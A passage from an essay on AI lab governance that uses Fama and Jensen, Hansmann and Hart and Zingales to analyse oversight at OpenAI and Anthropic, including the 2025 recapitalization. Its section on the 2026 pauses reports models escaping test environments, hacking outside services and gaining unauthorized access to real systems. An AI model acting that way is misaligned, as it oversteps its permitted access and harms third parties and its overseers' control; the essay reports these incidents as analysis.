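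In this example the check serves the mission but still makes the lab lose two races out of three. The benefit also depends on the rival believing that the check will hold, because a rival that expects the trustees to give way has no reason to relax.

The AI industry does not yet look much like this race. Several labs sell competing models, and a lab that loses one round can usually enter the next. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists an "existential race to capture market share" among the pressures that distort what labs spend on research, but a lab that comes second in market share still earns money. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the problem. The race model would fit much better if AI research became so fast that nobody could catch the first lab to automate it.

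### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two checked labs, both stopped parts of their work in 2026, which gives some idea of how large a handicap caution is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed several stops, the latest after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error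 to reach the internet.

The last column of the table applies the earlier arithmetic as if the whole lab had stopped growing while its rivals kept growing tenfold a year.

| Lab and time | What stopped | Length | Loss of relative size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February | Anthropic discarded part of a training run for Mythos Preview | 3 days | 2% |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | About a month | 17% |
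| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | 8% |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | "Several weeks" | 16% if four weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 7% |

These loss estimates are probably too high, because neither lab stopped all its work. Fortune reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products. Anthropic's April freeze stopped people from changing the environments, which is a much smaller restriction than stopping all training. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic's later stop as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic says it covered only the riskier environments.

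However, the lengths leave out some of the burden. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back a larger training run for future versions of Astra, its new flagship model, until 28 August. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

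OpenAI also has a continuing overhead from monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Even if this overhead applied to all of a lab's computing, it would put the lab only about a month behind if computing power grows tenfold a year. The delay would stay fixed as long as the percentage did, and rivals that adopt similar monitoring will face it too.

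None of these stops comes close to the 3.6 months that a lab could withstand in the earlier example. Repeated stops would be more serious. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. If it stopped for that long every year while its rivals kept growing tenfold a year, c would be about 0.16 and it would fall to half their size in a little over four years. Each pause would also do more damage if leads were short. A two-week delay takes 8% of the lead from a model that would have led the field for six months, and a third from one that would have led for six weeks.

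The effect on competition between the two labs was smaller still, because both paused. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the labs might end up on different release schedules, since Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. It told Axios that they gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The two labs fell behind Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI by the full time lost only if those three kept working at their usual pace.

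### Who ordered the pauses

Management appears to have ordered all of them. Sam Altman announced OpenAI's first pause himself, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that he said the company had acted independently. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI explained Astra's delay by citing its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities.

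OpenAI has a formal check that could have produced such a delay. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that a board committee can hold back releases for safety reasons. But OpenAI did not mention that committee or the Foundation in its accounts of the August pause and the delay to Astra. In September the company also withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News described this as the company's own choice in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

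Anthropic's security team directed the effort that began in April, and Anthropic's account of its later pauses does not mention the trust or the board. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but that promise did not force it to stop, because it had rolled the promise back in February, as Axios noted in its report on Astra.

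The pauses are therefore better evidence of how much caution sets a lab back than of the handicap from oversight. A founder-controlled lab might also have stopped training after its models hacked other companies, since lawsuits and angry governments are bad for profits. Only the extra time that a lab lost because of its overseers counts toward the handicap. There is no public evidence of any such loss, though managers may have stopped early because they expected the overseers to object.

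## Fama and Jensen on which organizational forms persist

Alchian's argument predicts that competition will change the mix of organizational forms, but not which forms will survive. The financial economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen tried to explain which ones do in two papers. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) begins with the claim that, "absent fiat", the form that survives in an activity is the one that delivers what customers demand at the lowest price while covering its costs. The companion paper, *Agency Problems and Residual Claims*, explains why particular forms suit particular activities.

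Fiat here means an order from somebody with the authority to impose a form. Fama and Jensen considered only private organizations that rely on voluntary contracts. They still counted legal constraints, along with technology, among the things that determine a form's costs, so the cheapest form under one country's laws may be expensive under another's.

Fama and Jensen wanted to explain why large companies came to dominate the economy even though their managers mostly spend other people's money. Adam Smith had expected "negligence and profusion" to follow from this (quoted in Ma and Shleifer, 2025, *The Invention of Corporate Governance*). Fama and Jensen thought that something in these companies' rules must limit the waste, so they examined who receives the profits and who takes part in each stage of a decision.

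### Residual claims and the four steps of a decision

A firm promises most of the people it contracts with a payment that is either fixed, such as a wage, or tied to a specific measure of performance. The residual claimants are entitled to the income left after those payments. Because the firm's income is uncertain and most of the promised payments are not, residual claimants bear most of the risk, and everyone else can worry less about how the firm does. Residual claimants also gain whenever costs fall, and lower costs allow lower prices.

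Fama and Jensen divided a decision into four steps:

1. Initiation: somebody proposes a use of the firm's resources.
2. Ratification: somebody chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: somebody carries them out.
4. Monitoring: somebody measures the results and sets rewards.

In an AI lab, researchers might propose a large training run, the board might approve the money, the researchers would train the model, and the board would judge whether the people in charge had done well. Proposing the run and training the model are decision management, while approving the money and judging the performance are decision control. Separating them means no individual has exclusive power over both for the same decision. A research director can still have decision control over her team's proposals while the chief executive has it over hers.

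The theory predicts that an organization will separate decision management from decision control if its managers bear only a small share of the financial consequences of their decisions. It also predicts that if a few people both manage and control decisions, they will hold most of the residual claims.

The reasoning depends on who has the relevant knowledge. In a small workshop, the owner may be the only person who knows enough either to make a decision or to check it, so it is efficient to let her do both. Outside shareholders would then have little protection, so they would pay little for shares. The simplest solution is for the owner to keep the shares and bear the losses from her own mistakes. The firm then needs a manager who is rich as well as able, and a manager with all her money in one firm may avoid risky investments that would lower its costs, but a small firm can usually tolerate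 these drawbacks.

Fama and Jensen call an organization complex when useful knowledge is spread among many people and is hard to pass on. A complex organization delegates decisions to the people who know most and has others check those decisions. If it also needs a lot of capital, it spreads the risk among many residual claimants. They cannot all take part in decisions, so they appoint a board. Complexity is different from size. A research university with a small faculty can be complex, while a mutual fund with huge assets can be simple if it depends on the knowledge of one or two people.

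### Five forms

The same reasoning accounts for several forms that look very different.

| Form | Residual claimants | Main restraints on managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closely held firm | The people who run it, often with relatives or business associates | They pay for their own mistakes |
| Open corporation | Stockholders, who need no other role and can sell freely | A board, the share price and the threat of takeover |
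| Large professional partnership | The partners | Partners watch one another, share liability and elect a managing committee |
| Financial mutual | Customers, such as depositors or policyholders | Customers can withdraw their money |
| Donor-funded nonprofit | Nobody | A board consisting mostly of substantial donors |

An open corporation can put insiders on its board because, as a last resort, an outsider can buy enough shares to replace a board that fails. Fama and Jensen thought outside directors would resist colluding with managers because most of them have careers elsewhere that depend on a reputation for good judgement.

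Customers of a mutual have a different last resort, which is to withdraw assets from its managers' control, as depositors do when they leave a mutual savings bank. Customers who leave an ordinary company take away only their future purchases, and the managers keep control of what the company already owns. The same is true of customers who switch AI labs, so their departure is a weaker restraint than a depositor's, though it may still harm the lab.

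A donor to a hospital with stockholders may see the gift paid out as dividends, and it is hard to write a contract that prevents this. A nonprofit avoids this conflict because it has no residual claimants. Its managers could still spend the gift on themselves, so donors also want a board that controls them. Because nobody can take over a nonprofit by buying its shares, its board usually has few insiders. The members are mostly unpaid donors, whose own gifts show other donors that they take the job seriously.

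### Hansmann's contract failure

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann had already offered a related explanation, contract failure, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Contract failure occurs when buyers cannot judge what they are getting well enough to hold the seller to the bargain. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, call contract failure the leading economic theory of why nonprofit businesses exist.

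Suppose a woman pays for her father's place in a nursing home and cannot see how the staff treat him at night. If the home cuts its night staff, a for-profit owner can pocket the savings. A nonprofit home may also make a profit, but a rule called the nondistribution constraint bars it from distributing that profit to the people who control it. Its managers therefore have less to gain from cheating, so the daughter may reasonably trust the nonprofit more and even pay extra for it.

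Hansmann thought that contract failure was much stronger for donors than for customers of this kind. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor to famine relief, who pays for food that strangers eat in another country. Ira Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) used the distinction to object that contract failure, though it helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors, confuses the analysis of those that serve customers.

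Others doubt that the constraint makes sellers honest at all. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that managers want leisure as well as income. Poor service takes less effort, so a nonprofit manager who cannot keep the profits still has a reason to provide it. Buyers who cannot recognize good quality will not pay for it, so the price falls and every seller has to offer the cheapest version. Adopting the nonprofit form does not solve this, because bad providers can adopt it too, and inefficient ones give up less by doing so. Hwang and Lund cite an earlier empirical study by Anup Malani and Guy David, which looked at whether nonprofits mention their status in their advertising and also argued against treating that status as a signal of quality.

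The argument about leisure is less convincing when managers care about the work itself. A nurse who founded a home to look after old people doesn't see looking after them only as effort. But the buyer then has to know which managers care, and can't tell from the legal form alone.

Contract failure, in which customers cannot judge what they are buying, also does not explain some successful firms. For example, a foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, even though customers can judge beer by drinking it. Hwang and Lund propose that a sincere purpose can replace shareholder control by giving managers direction, motivating staff, and encouraging outsiders to object when the firm strays. They use Anthropic as their opening example. Their theory gives a checked lab a possible advantage that does not depend on customers being unable to judge its product. However, they define success broadly, including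 quality and working conditions, and admit that it is hard to quantify and that part of their evidence is anecdotal.

### What the theory predicts for a frontier lab

Frontier labs are complex in Fama and Jensen's sense because knowledge about data, chips, model behaviour and customers is spread among many specialists, and no chief executive can have all of it. Labs also need large amounts of risky assets, which Fama and Jensen considered a reason to issue common stock that anyone can buy. Their theory therefore predicts that a mature frontier lab will be an open corporation, or part of one, with a board that can dismiss its chief executive.

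Fama and Jensen's theory fits OpenAI's change from a pure nonprofit to a company with investors fairly well. Under the theory, the nonprofit form helps attract donations, and OpenAI would have converted because it needed more capital than donors were likely to give. But the theory doesn't explain why a charity would keep control afterwards, since investors who provide most of the money would want a board that answers to them.

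Anthropic's history also partly fits Fama and Jensen's prediction that outsiders who put venture capital into a small firm would insist on separating decision management from decision control. Before the listing, Anthropic's investors had their own director but not a board majority.

The claim about prices is harder to test, because a lab can charge low prices while investors are willing to cover its losses, even if its organizational form is expensive to run.

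Fiat also plays some part, since California intervened in OpenAI's restructuring. Ma and Shleifer add a more general reason for caution. They argue that in countries where the law protects investors poorly, small shareholders expect to be cheated, so large companies remain under a dominant owner. Fama and Jensen's open corporation, with its scattered shareholders and powerful board, is unusual in most of the world, and its success in the United States depends partly on American law.

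### The founder nobody can remove

A founder-controlled lab fits Fama and Jensen's theory poorly. They predict that a person who dominates both the management and the control of decisions will hold most of the residual claims, as in a family workshop. But at a listed company whose founder has extra votes, the public may own most of the shares and bear most of the losses without being able to remove the founder.

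Fama and Jensen expected a firm to suffer in the competition for survival if its chief executive was dominant in the sense that nobody else controlled the executive's decisions. But they thought dominance more often meant that the executive was good at working with the board, and they pointed out that boards regularly dismiss executives who had seemed dominant. That reasoning doesn't apply to a founder with enough votes to choose the directors.

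A better defence is that founders often have most of their wealth in the company. Ma and Shleifer give the example of a chief executive who owns 5% of a $1 billion company and has no other wealth. If he spends $100 million of the company's money on a worthless project, he loses $5 million, a tenth of his wealth, so he would have to enjoy the project a great deal to want it.

This defence applies better to waste than to self-dealing, because the same executive gains a dollar and loses only five cents when he moves a dollar from the company into his own pocket. It may also fail for AI, where a founder could value being first to build a very powerful system far more than the money at stake. Investors in such a lab would pay most of the cost of pursuing an ambition they might not share.

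Evidence from ordinary companies gives the theory some support. Ma and Shleifer report a 1988 study by Randall Morck and colleagues, which found that large American companies tended to have higher market values, relative to their assets, when managers owned more of the shares. At very high levels of ownership, where nobody could challenge the controlling shareholders, value appeared to decline. This is a correlation, so it is weak evidence about any particular founder. A founder with extra votes may be a worse case than the owners in that study, since he can be equally safe from challenge while owning much less of the company.

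The three unchecked labs have parent companies, so there can be separation between the lab and its parent even if nobody can overrule the founders at the top. The head of Google DeepMind, for example, presumably needs approval from Google's executives for a very large budget. That separation may be enough to catch an engineer's bad proposal, but it doesn't restrain the people who control the parent.

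### Whom the controllers protect

The controllers in Fama and Jensen's account protect people who put in money, whether stockholders, partners or donors. Anthropic's trust is supposed to protect humanity, which has not invested in the company and cannot dismiss the trustees, so the theory does not clearly favour checked labs.

Like other residual claimants, Anthropic's stockholders have to worry that managers will waste their money. They also have to worry that a majority of the directors will put the mission first. Under Fama and Jensen's theory, they therefore have a reason to pay less for their shares than they would if the board were devoted to their returns. They might accept the arrangement if the trust also made managers more careful, or if they valued the mission themselves, but neither reason comes from the theory.

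According to Ma and Shleifer, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1988 that it is most efficient to attach votes to claims on profits. Anyone who wants control then has to pay for the profits too, instead of buying the votes cheaply and exploiting the other shareholders. Anthropic's design departs further from this standard than a founder's extra votes do, because a founder's shares pay dividends when other shares do, while the trust's stock pays nothing. The danger Grossman and Hart described is small if the trust never sells its stock, but outside shareholders then can't hope for a takeover to remove bad directors.

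The trustees' incentives also differ from those of the controllers in the theory, where a nonprofit's directors show they are serious by giving their own money and a corporation's outside directors want to be known as good judges of business. Hwang and Lund note that Anthropic's founders chose trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees may care about their standing in those fields, which could make them willing to refuse a dangerous release but could also make them avoid a fight that would look reckless if they lost.

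Neither checked lab has the nondistribution constraint on which Hansmann's argument depends. Anthropic's stockholders, including its founders, can profit if the company cuts a precaution. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but others own 74% of the company under it. In both cases, only the overseers have no personal claim on the profits. A customer who trusts the lab for this reason has to believe that the overseers know what the managers are doing and will stop them when necessary. The daughter in Hansmann's example didn't have to believe as much, because the constraint reduced the managers' own reward for cheating.

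### Is safety part of what customers demand?

Fama and Jensen's condition refers to what customers demand, so a check can pay for itself if customers want the assurance it gives. Some kinds of safety clearly benefit the buyer. For example, a company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to keep them confidential and not delete them. The company can compare two models' bookkeeping skills in an afternoon, but it cannot easily tell how either will behave in a rare situation next year. That difficulty is a case of contract failure, and an overseer who can hold back an unreliable model may be worth something to the buyer.

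Other kinds of safety mostly benefit people who are not customers. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, or breaks into another company's computers as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the victims may never have bought anything from the lab. Suppose a check costs a lab $1 billion a year and reduces expected harm to the world by $10 billion a year, spread evenly over eight billion people. Each person gains $1.25 a year. If the lab has 300 million customers, together they gain $375 million. The world gains ten times what the check costs, but customers would not cover that cost even if each paid the full value of their own protection. Most would pay less, because each would be almost as safe if somebody else paid.

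Customers may still pay for safety because they care about strangers. To that extent they are donors, and the distinction between donors and customers becomes useful again. A customer who pays extra to reduce the risk of a catastrophe cannot observe whether the payment prevented one. Contract failure is therefore strongest for the kind of safety that the fewest customers have a selfish reason to buy.

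The form may also be a poor guide for customers who do want safety. *Agents Without Principals* points out that the nondistribution constraint cannot help anyone choose between two nonprofits. Similarly, knowing that Anthropic and OpenAI are both checked does not help a customer judge which is safer. The same article warns that an organization without shareholders demanding profits may become so inefficient that it costs its customers more than the profits would have. Customers also have less reason to rely on a trust if outside evaluators can test models directly. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* makes a similar argument about other remedies for buyers' ignorance.

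That article also argues that the supply of people who want to run nonprofits explains the sector better than demand from buyers does. Anthropic may be an example, because its founders left OpenAI over concerns about safety and set up the trust themselves. Customers might have valued the trust later, but its existence is not evidence that they asked for it.

### Harm to third parties

An organizational form can undercut its rivals by making outsiders bear some of its costs. A factory that dumps its waste in a river may charge less than one that treats its waste, and under Fama and Jensen's condition the polluter would be the survivor. They described an organization as a set of contracts among its customers and its suppliers of labour, capital and other inputs. People downstream have no contract with the factory, so its costs don't include the harm they suffer unless the law requires it to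 pay.

Fama and Jensen could reply that the law often makes companies pay for the harm they cause. An organizational form's costs depend partly on legal constraints, so if courts make a polluter pay, treating the waste may become cheaper than dumping it. Likewise, if an AI lab were fully liable for accidents, a board that prevented them would save the lab money and help it deliver its product at the lowest price.

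But liability works poorly for the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $200 million a year. A precaution costing $500 million a year would be worthwhile for the public but not for the company's owners. Overseers who answer to the mission would have a reason to insist on it, but the lab would then have higher costs than a rival that went without.

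### Survival, efficiency and circular reasoning

A form's survival does not prove that it is efficient, even when it does no harm to outsiders. Some of today's forms may be disappearing, and the *Special Issue Introduction* notes that the variety we observe need not be the steady state that any theory of selection predicts. A form can also last because the people who benefit from it have the power to keep it. A founder with a majority of the votes can keep control for as long as the company has money, even if another form would serve its customers better.

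In 1983 Jensen and Fama explained why the open corporation survives. By 1989, as Ma and Shleifer recount, Jensen considered the widely held public company obsolete and expected firms with heavy debts and concentrated ownership to replace it. Private equity did grow into a large industry, with about $350 billion of deals in 2019, but it did not replace public companies. Jensen had helped invent the theory and had thousands of companies to study in the industry he knew best, and he still misjudged which form would survive, so forecasts about five AI labs deserve less confidence.

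A more basic objection is that the argument is circular. If "efficient" only means "able to survive", the claim that efficient forms survive is true by definition and cannot predict anything. Biologists have faced the same charge over the survival of the fittest. Brady argues in *Natural Selection and the Criteria by Which a Theory Is Judged* that natural selection is not a tautology if one states how an organism interacts causally with its environment. He thinks the more serious critics object instead that biologists apply the theory in a way that no observation could refute.

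Fama and Jensen have a good answer to the first charge. They started from who bears the risk and who has the knowledge, and used that to predict how each organization would divide its decisions, rather than simply calling the survivors efficient. Evidence of many large nonprofits whose managers answer to nobody could prove them wrong.

Fama and Jensen found one such case themselves, the Roman Catholic Church. It relies on donations, but it has no board of donors with effective control, and the Pope's discretion seems to have no limit. They argued that other rules partly replace a board. Priests who take a vow of chastity have no families to enrich, and their training has little value outside the Church, so their interests depend on its survival. This explanation could be tested, which matters because it could otherwise look like an invention to save the theory. Fama and Jensen predicted that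 if the Church lets its priests marry, it will need some other control over its money, such as councils of lay members.

Their treatment of dominant chief executives is more vulnerable to Brady's second complaint. If a firm with a dominant executive fails, a defender of the theory can blame the lack of separation. If it thrives, the defender can say that the executive must have worked well with the board. To avoid this with AI labs, one would have to classify every lab, checked or founder-controlled, by its voting rules before knowing how it performs, and then measure its costs separately from its survival. For instance, one could test whether founder-controlled labs spend more on failed projects than other labs of similar size, or whether investors demand a higher return for funding them.

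## How a lab can survive while its checks disappear

Alchian, Fama and Jensen explain the mix of organizational forms mainly by selection, in which firms with an expensive form lose ground to cheaper rivals. But a firm can also change its form and stay in business. Frontier labs have been too few, and the industry too young, for selection to work among them, while a lab can change its form whenever someone with the authority to amend its rules has a reason to do so.

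A handicap too small to eliminate a lab can still give its shareholders reason to remove the checks that cause it. Suppose outside control lowers the value of a $1 trillion lab by 1%. No rival could put the lab out of business because of that, but its shareholders would gain about $10 billion if the control ended, so they have good reason to press for a change. An account of conversion has to explain who presses for it and why people who value the checks give way.

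### The bidder and the small shareholder

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) proposed a mechanism they called amoral drift, in which a company gradually loses its social commitments under market pressure. The shareholders in their model are ordinary people who care about more than money but count the harm a company does only when they feel responsible for it. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which 10% to 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that the visitor might be a fundraiser, perhaps because people who would feel obliged to give preferred not to face the choice.

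Suppose a company can earn $100 million cleanly, or $150 million while doing $60 million of damage to outsiders. Let λ be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a shareholder puts on that damage. She will vote for the clean option if λ is greater than (150 − 100)/60, or 5/6. If every shareholder has a λ of 0.9, they would value the dirty option at only $96 million and all vote against it.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 million for the company. He will buy any shares offered to him, and if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values the company at $110 million. A small shareholder knows that her decision almost certainly won't affect the result, so she does not feel responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, she gets more by selling now than by waiting. If it fails, she has still sold at the higher price and can buy her shares back for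 less. All the shareholders reason this way and sell, and the bidder makes $30 million by running the company in a way that they would have voted down.

A board that expects a takeover bid can protect itself by choosing the dirty option first. The shares are then worth $150 million, so the bidder has nothing to gain. The commitment disappears without a takeover, and the same directors may still be in charge.

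Nobody has a matching incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up. The buyer would have to pay at least $150 million for a company that will earn $100 million once it is clean. In the model, the buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from preventing the damage, and would also rather someone else paid to prevent it.

Hart and Zingales thought this danger had shrunk in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and companies have defences that in effect require a bidder to win a vote. But they thought many directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximize the share price, and so may drift even when no one is bidding for the company.

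The takeover mechanism does not apply well to the checked labs. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation choose most or all of their companies' directors, so a bidder who bought every ordinary share would still not control either board.

### What founders can do about it

Hart and Zingales considered ways a founder might protect a commitment after selling her shares. She can keep shares with extra votes, but the firm then has the problems of founder control. Spelling out the right decision in a charter would require foreseeing too much. A statement of purpose, like that of a benefit corporation, is easier to write, but they doubted anyone could enforce it, because courts rarely second-guess directors' business judgement.

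She can also appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors. This works well at charitable foundations, which mostly decide where to give money. Hart and Zingales thought it worked less well at companies because it also protects incompetent managers. They mentioned combining a foundation with a company, as at Carlsberg, only as an interesting possibility. They preferred to let shareholders vote on policy, since a small shareholder who would sell to the bidder may still vote against him.

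Hart and Zingales also questioned whether competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company can make 100 units at a cost of $6 each if it is dirty and $8 each if it is clean. At a price of $10, staying clean costs the shareholders $200 in profit. If competition lowers the price to $7, the dirty company would earn only $100, so shareholders have less to lose by refusing to run it that way. But if they refuse, the company has to close, because it cannot cover the cost of clean production at $7. Hart and Zingales acknowledged that managers and workers who want the company to survive might persuade shareholders to accept dirty production.

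### Staff and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, addresses the part of the problem that Hart and Zingales left aside. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against shareholders when the greater threat came from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers whom the labs depend on and who also have a large stake in the labs' future profits.

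Start-ups create superstakeholders because they are short of cash. The best researchers and the owners of large data centres can demand high prices, which a young lab pays partly in shares. Owning shares changes what they want from the lab. An engineer paid only a salary mostly wants her employer to last. If she also has $5 million in shares, and the overseers refuse a release that would have raised the share price by 10%, the refusal costs her $500,000.

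An engineer who owns shares in the lab has more power than an outside investor with the same shares. If she is unhappy, she can take her skills to a competitor, whereas an unhappy investor can sell to somebody else without directly harming the lab. A cloud company also has power over the lab because it can stop supplying computing power. According to the chapter, a board can be safe from its shareholders and still have to give in to employees or suppliers.

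The chapter considers two remedies. A lab could give staff more shares if it meets safety goals, but somebody has to measure safety, and a bonus awarded after three years cannot reflect a danger that appears after ten. It could also borrow on terms that penalize it for abandoning its mission. For example, the debt could convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting existing shareholders. The lab could then pay its staff in cash, provided enough lenders cared about the mission and would accept a low return.

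Labs also copy one another, with or without pressure from staff. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) describe three processes that make organizations in the same field alike. Roughly, organizations obey the same authorities (coercive), copy each other when unsure (mimetic), and hire people with the same professional training (normative). As an example of copying, Altman's May 2025 letter to OpenAI's staff justified the move to a public benefit corporation (PBC) partly on the ground that PBCs had become the standard for labs such as Anthropic and xAI (OpenAI, 2025). xAI had actually given up its benefit status a year earlier. Such copying can spread the legal label of a checked lab without the trust or charity that checks it.

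### OpenAI from charity to capped profit

OpenAI's history shows all of these pressures. Its founders and first funders, including Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that this group wanted control over the technology without a duty to maximize profit. The directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, and normally only a director or a state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties.

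The founders concluded that they could not raise enough in donations to compete, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. Investors could earn no more than a hundred times what they put in. The partnership agreement gave the charitable purpose priority over profit, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's board kept control of both the nonprofit and the subsidiary.

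OpenAI kept its checks in 2019, but it also began to give its employees and Microsoft the power to defeat them later. Employees moved to the new entities and received equity there. Microsoft became both a major investor and the supplier of computing power, and much of its investment reportedly took the form of cloud credits. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

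### The failed dismissal of 2023

The employees who threatened to leave after Altman's dismissal in November 2023 wrote a letter demanding that he return and the directors resign. Fan and Nguyen recount that the letter also named two people the staff wanted on the new board. One of them, Bret Taylor, became its chair. Only one of the directors who had removed Altman, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

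OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that outside investors were withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares, and that some considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Three months after Altman's return, employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

It's harder to show that money was their reason for signing. The letter accused the board of incompetence and of endangering the company's work, and the board had explained the dismissal only in vague terms. Employees with no shares might have signed for those reasons, or out of loyalty to Altman. The chapter describes its account of the motives as speculative. The episode is strong evidence that staff and a supplier together could overrule the board, but weaker evidence that they did so because they had a stake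 in the profits.

Nobody had to amend a document. The nonprofit could still dismiss the chief executive the next day, but any later board would have to expect the same response.

### The plan to end the charity's control

Altman then tried to change the documents too. According to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025), he had been considering a new structure since his dismissal, as the cost of ChatGPT soared, and he wanted the company to be independent of the nonprofit. The dismissal and the rising cost each gave him a reason to restructure, so one cannot tell how much of the plan was about money and how much was about preventing another dismissal.

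The law stopped OpenAI's plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had formally proposed it. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as its beneficiary. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated, since his office supervises charitable assets in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement attributes the change to talks with the two offices and with civic leaders.

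SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, apparently did not require the change. The Decoder (2025) reports that, according to Altman, SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion even though the nonprofit would stay in control. This is only one investor, and the assurance comes from Altman, but it is evidence against the claim that a frontier lab has to give up outside control to raise money.

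OpenAI dropped the cap on investors' profits. Altman's letter explained that the cap had made sense when one lab might dominate, but not in a world with many. But if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the cap would rarely apply, and investors would gain little from its removal. They gain a great deal only if OpenAI comes to dominate, which is the case the cap was meant for.

### What OpenAI kept and lost in 2025

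The two attorneys general conditionally allowed the recapitalization to go ahead in October 2025. The table compares the new arrangement with the one from 2019.

| | Capped-profit structure | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' returns | At most 100 times the investment | No limit |
| The charity's share | What remained above the caps | 26%, plus more if the share price rises over tenfold in 15 years |
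| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Profit and mission | The charitable purpose has priority | Directors balance them, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |
| Halting a release | A committee of the nonprofit's board | The same committee, with a contractual right of approval |

OpenAI lost the limit on profit and the general priority of the mission, but it kept the power that makes it a checked lab and accepted stricter safety terms than an ordinary public benefit corporation. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the safety committee can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend all the company's board meetings but cannot serve on the board.

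The exception for safety and security is important, but Bracy points out that the company's articles do not define those terms. Directors could treat the launch of a chatbot for teenagers as a safety issue or a commercial one, and if they treat it as commercial, they may weigh shareholders' returns.

The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the special stock that carries its control. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The notice would give Bonta's office time to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision.

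California Attorney General Bonta bargained for economic benefits as well as safety in the agreement with OpenAI. The first item keeps the company's headquarters in California, and the preamble dwells on jobs and tax revenue. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the promise to stay in the state alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. A state that wants to keep a large employer may be reluctant to enforce its conditions if the employer threatens to leave.

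The need for capital shaped the rest of the deal. OpenAI said the recapitalization would let it raise the money its mission required. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft, which had helped reverse Altman's dismissal, now had less power to cut off OpenAI's computing supply and a larger direct interest in its growth.

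The Foundation's own interests changed as well. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presents the stake as an advantage, because the charity will have more to spend on health and protection against AI risks as the company succeeds. But if the Foundation blocked a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the charity would lose about $13 billion. The directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they would have to weigh a possible disaster against medical research the charity could no longer fund. In Fama and Jensen's theory, residual claimants watch costs closely, and the Foundation has become a residual claimant in the company it oversees.

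### The Foundation's board in 2026

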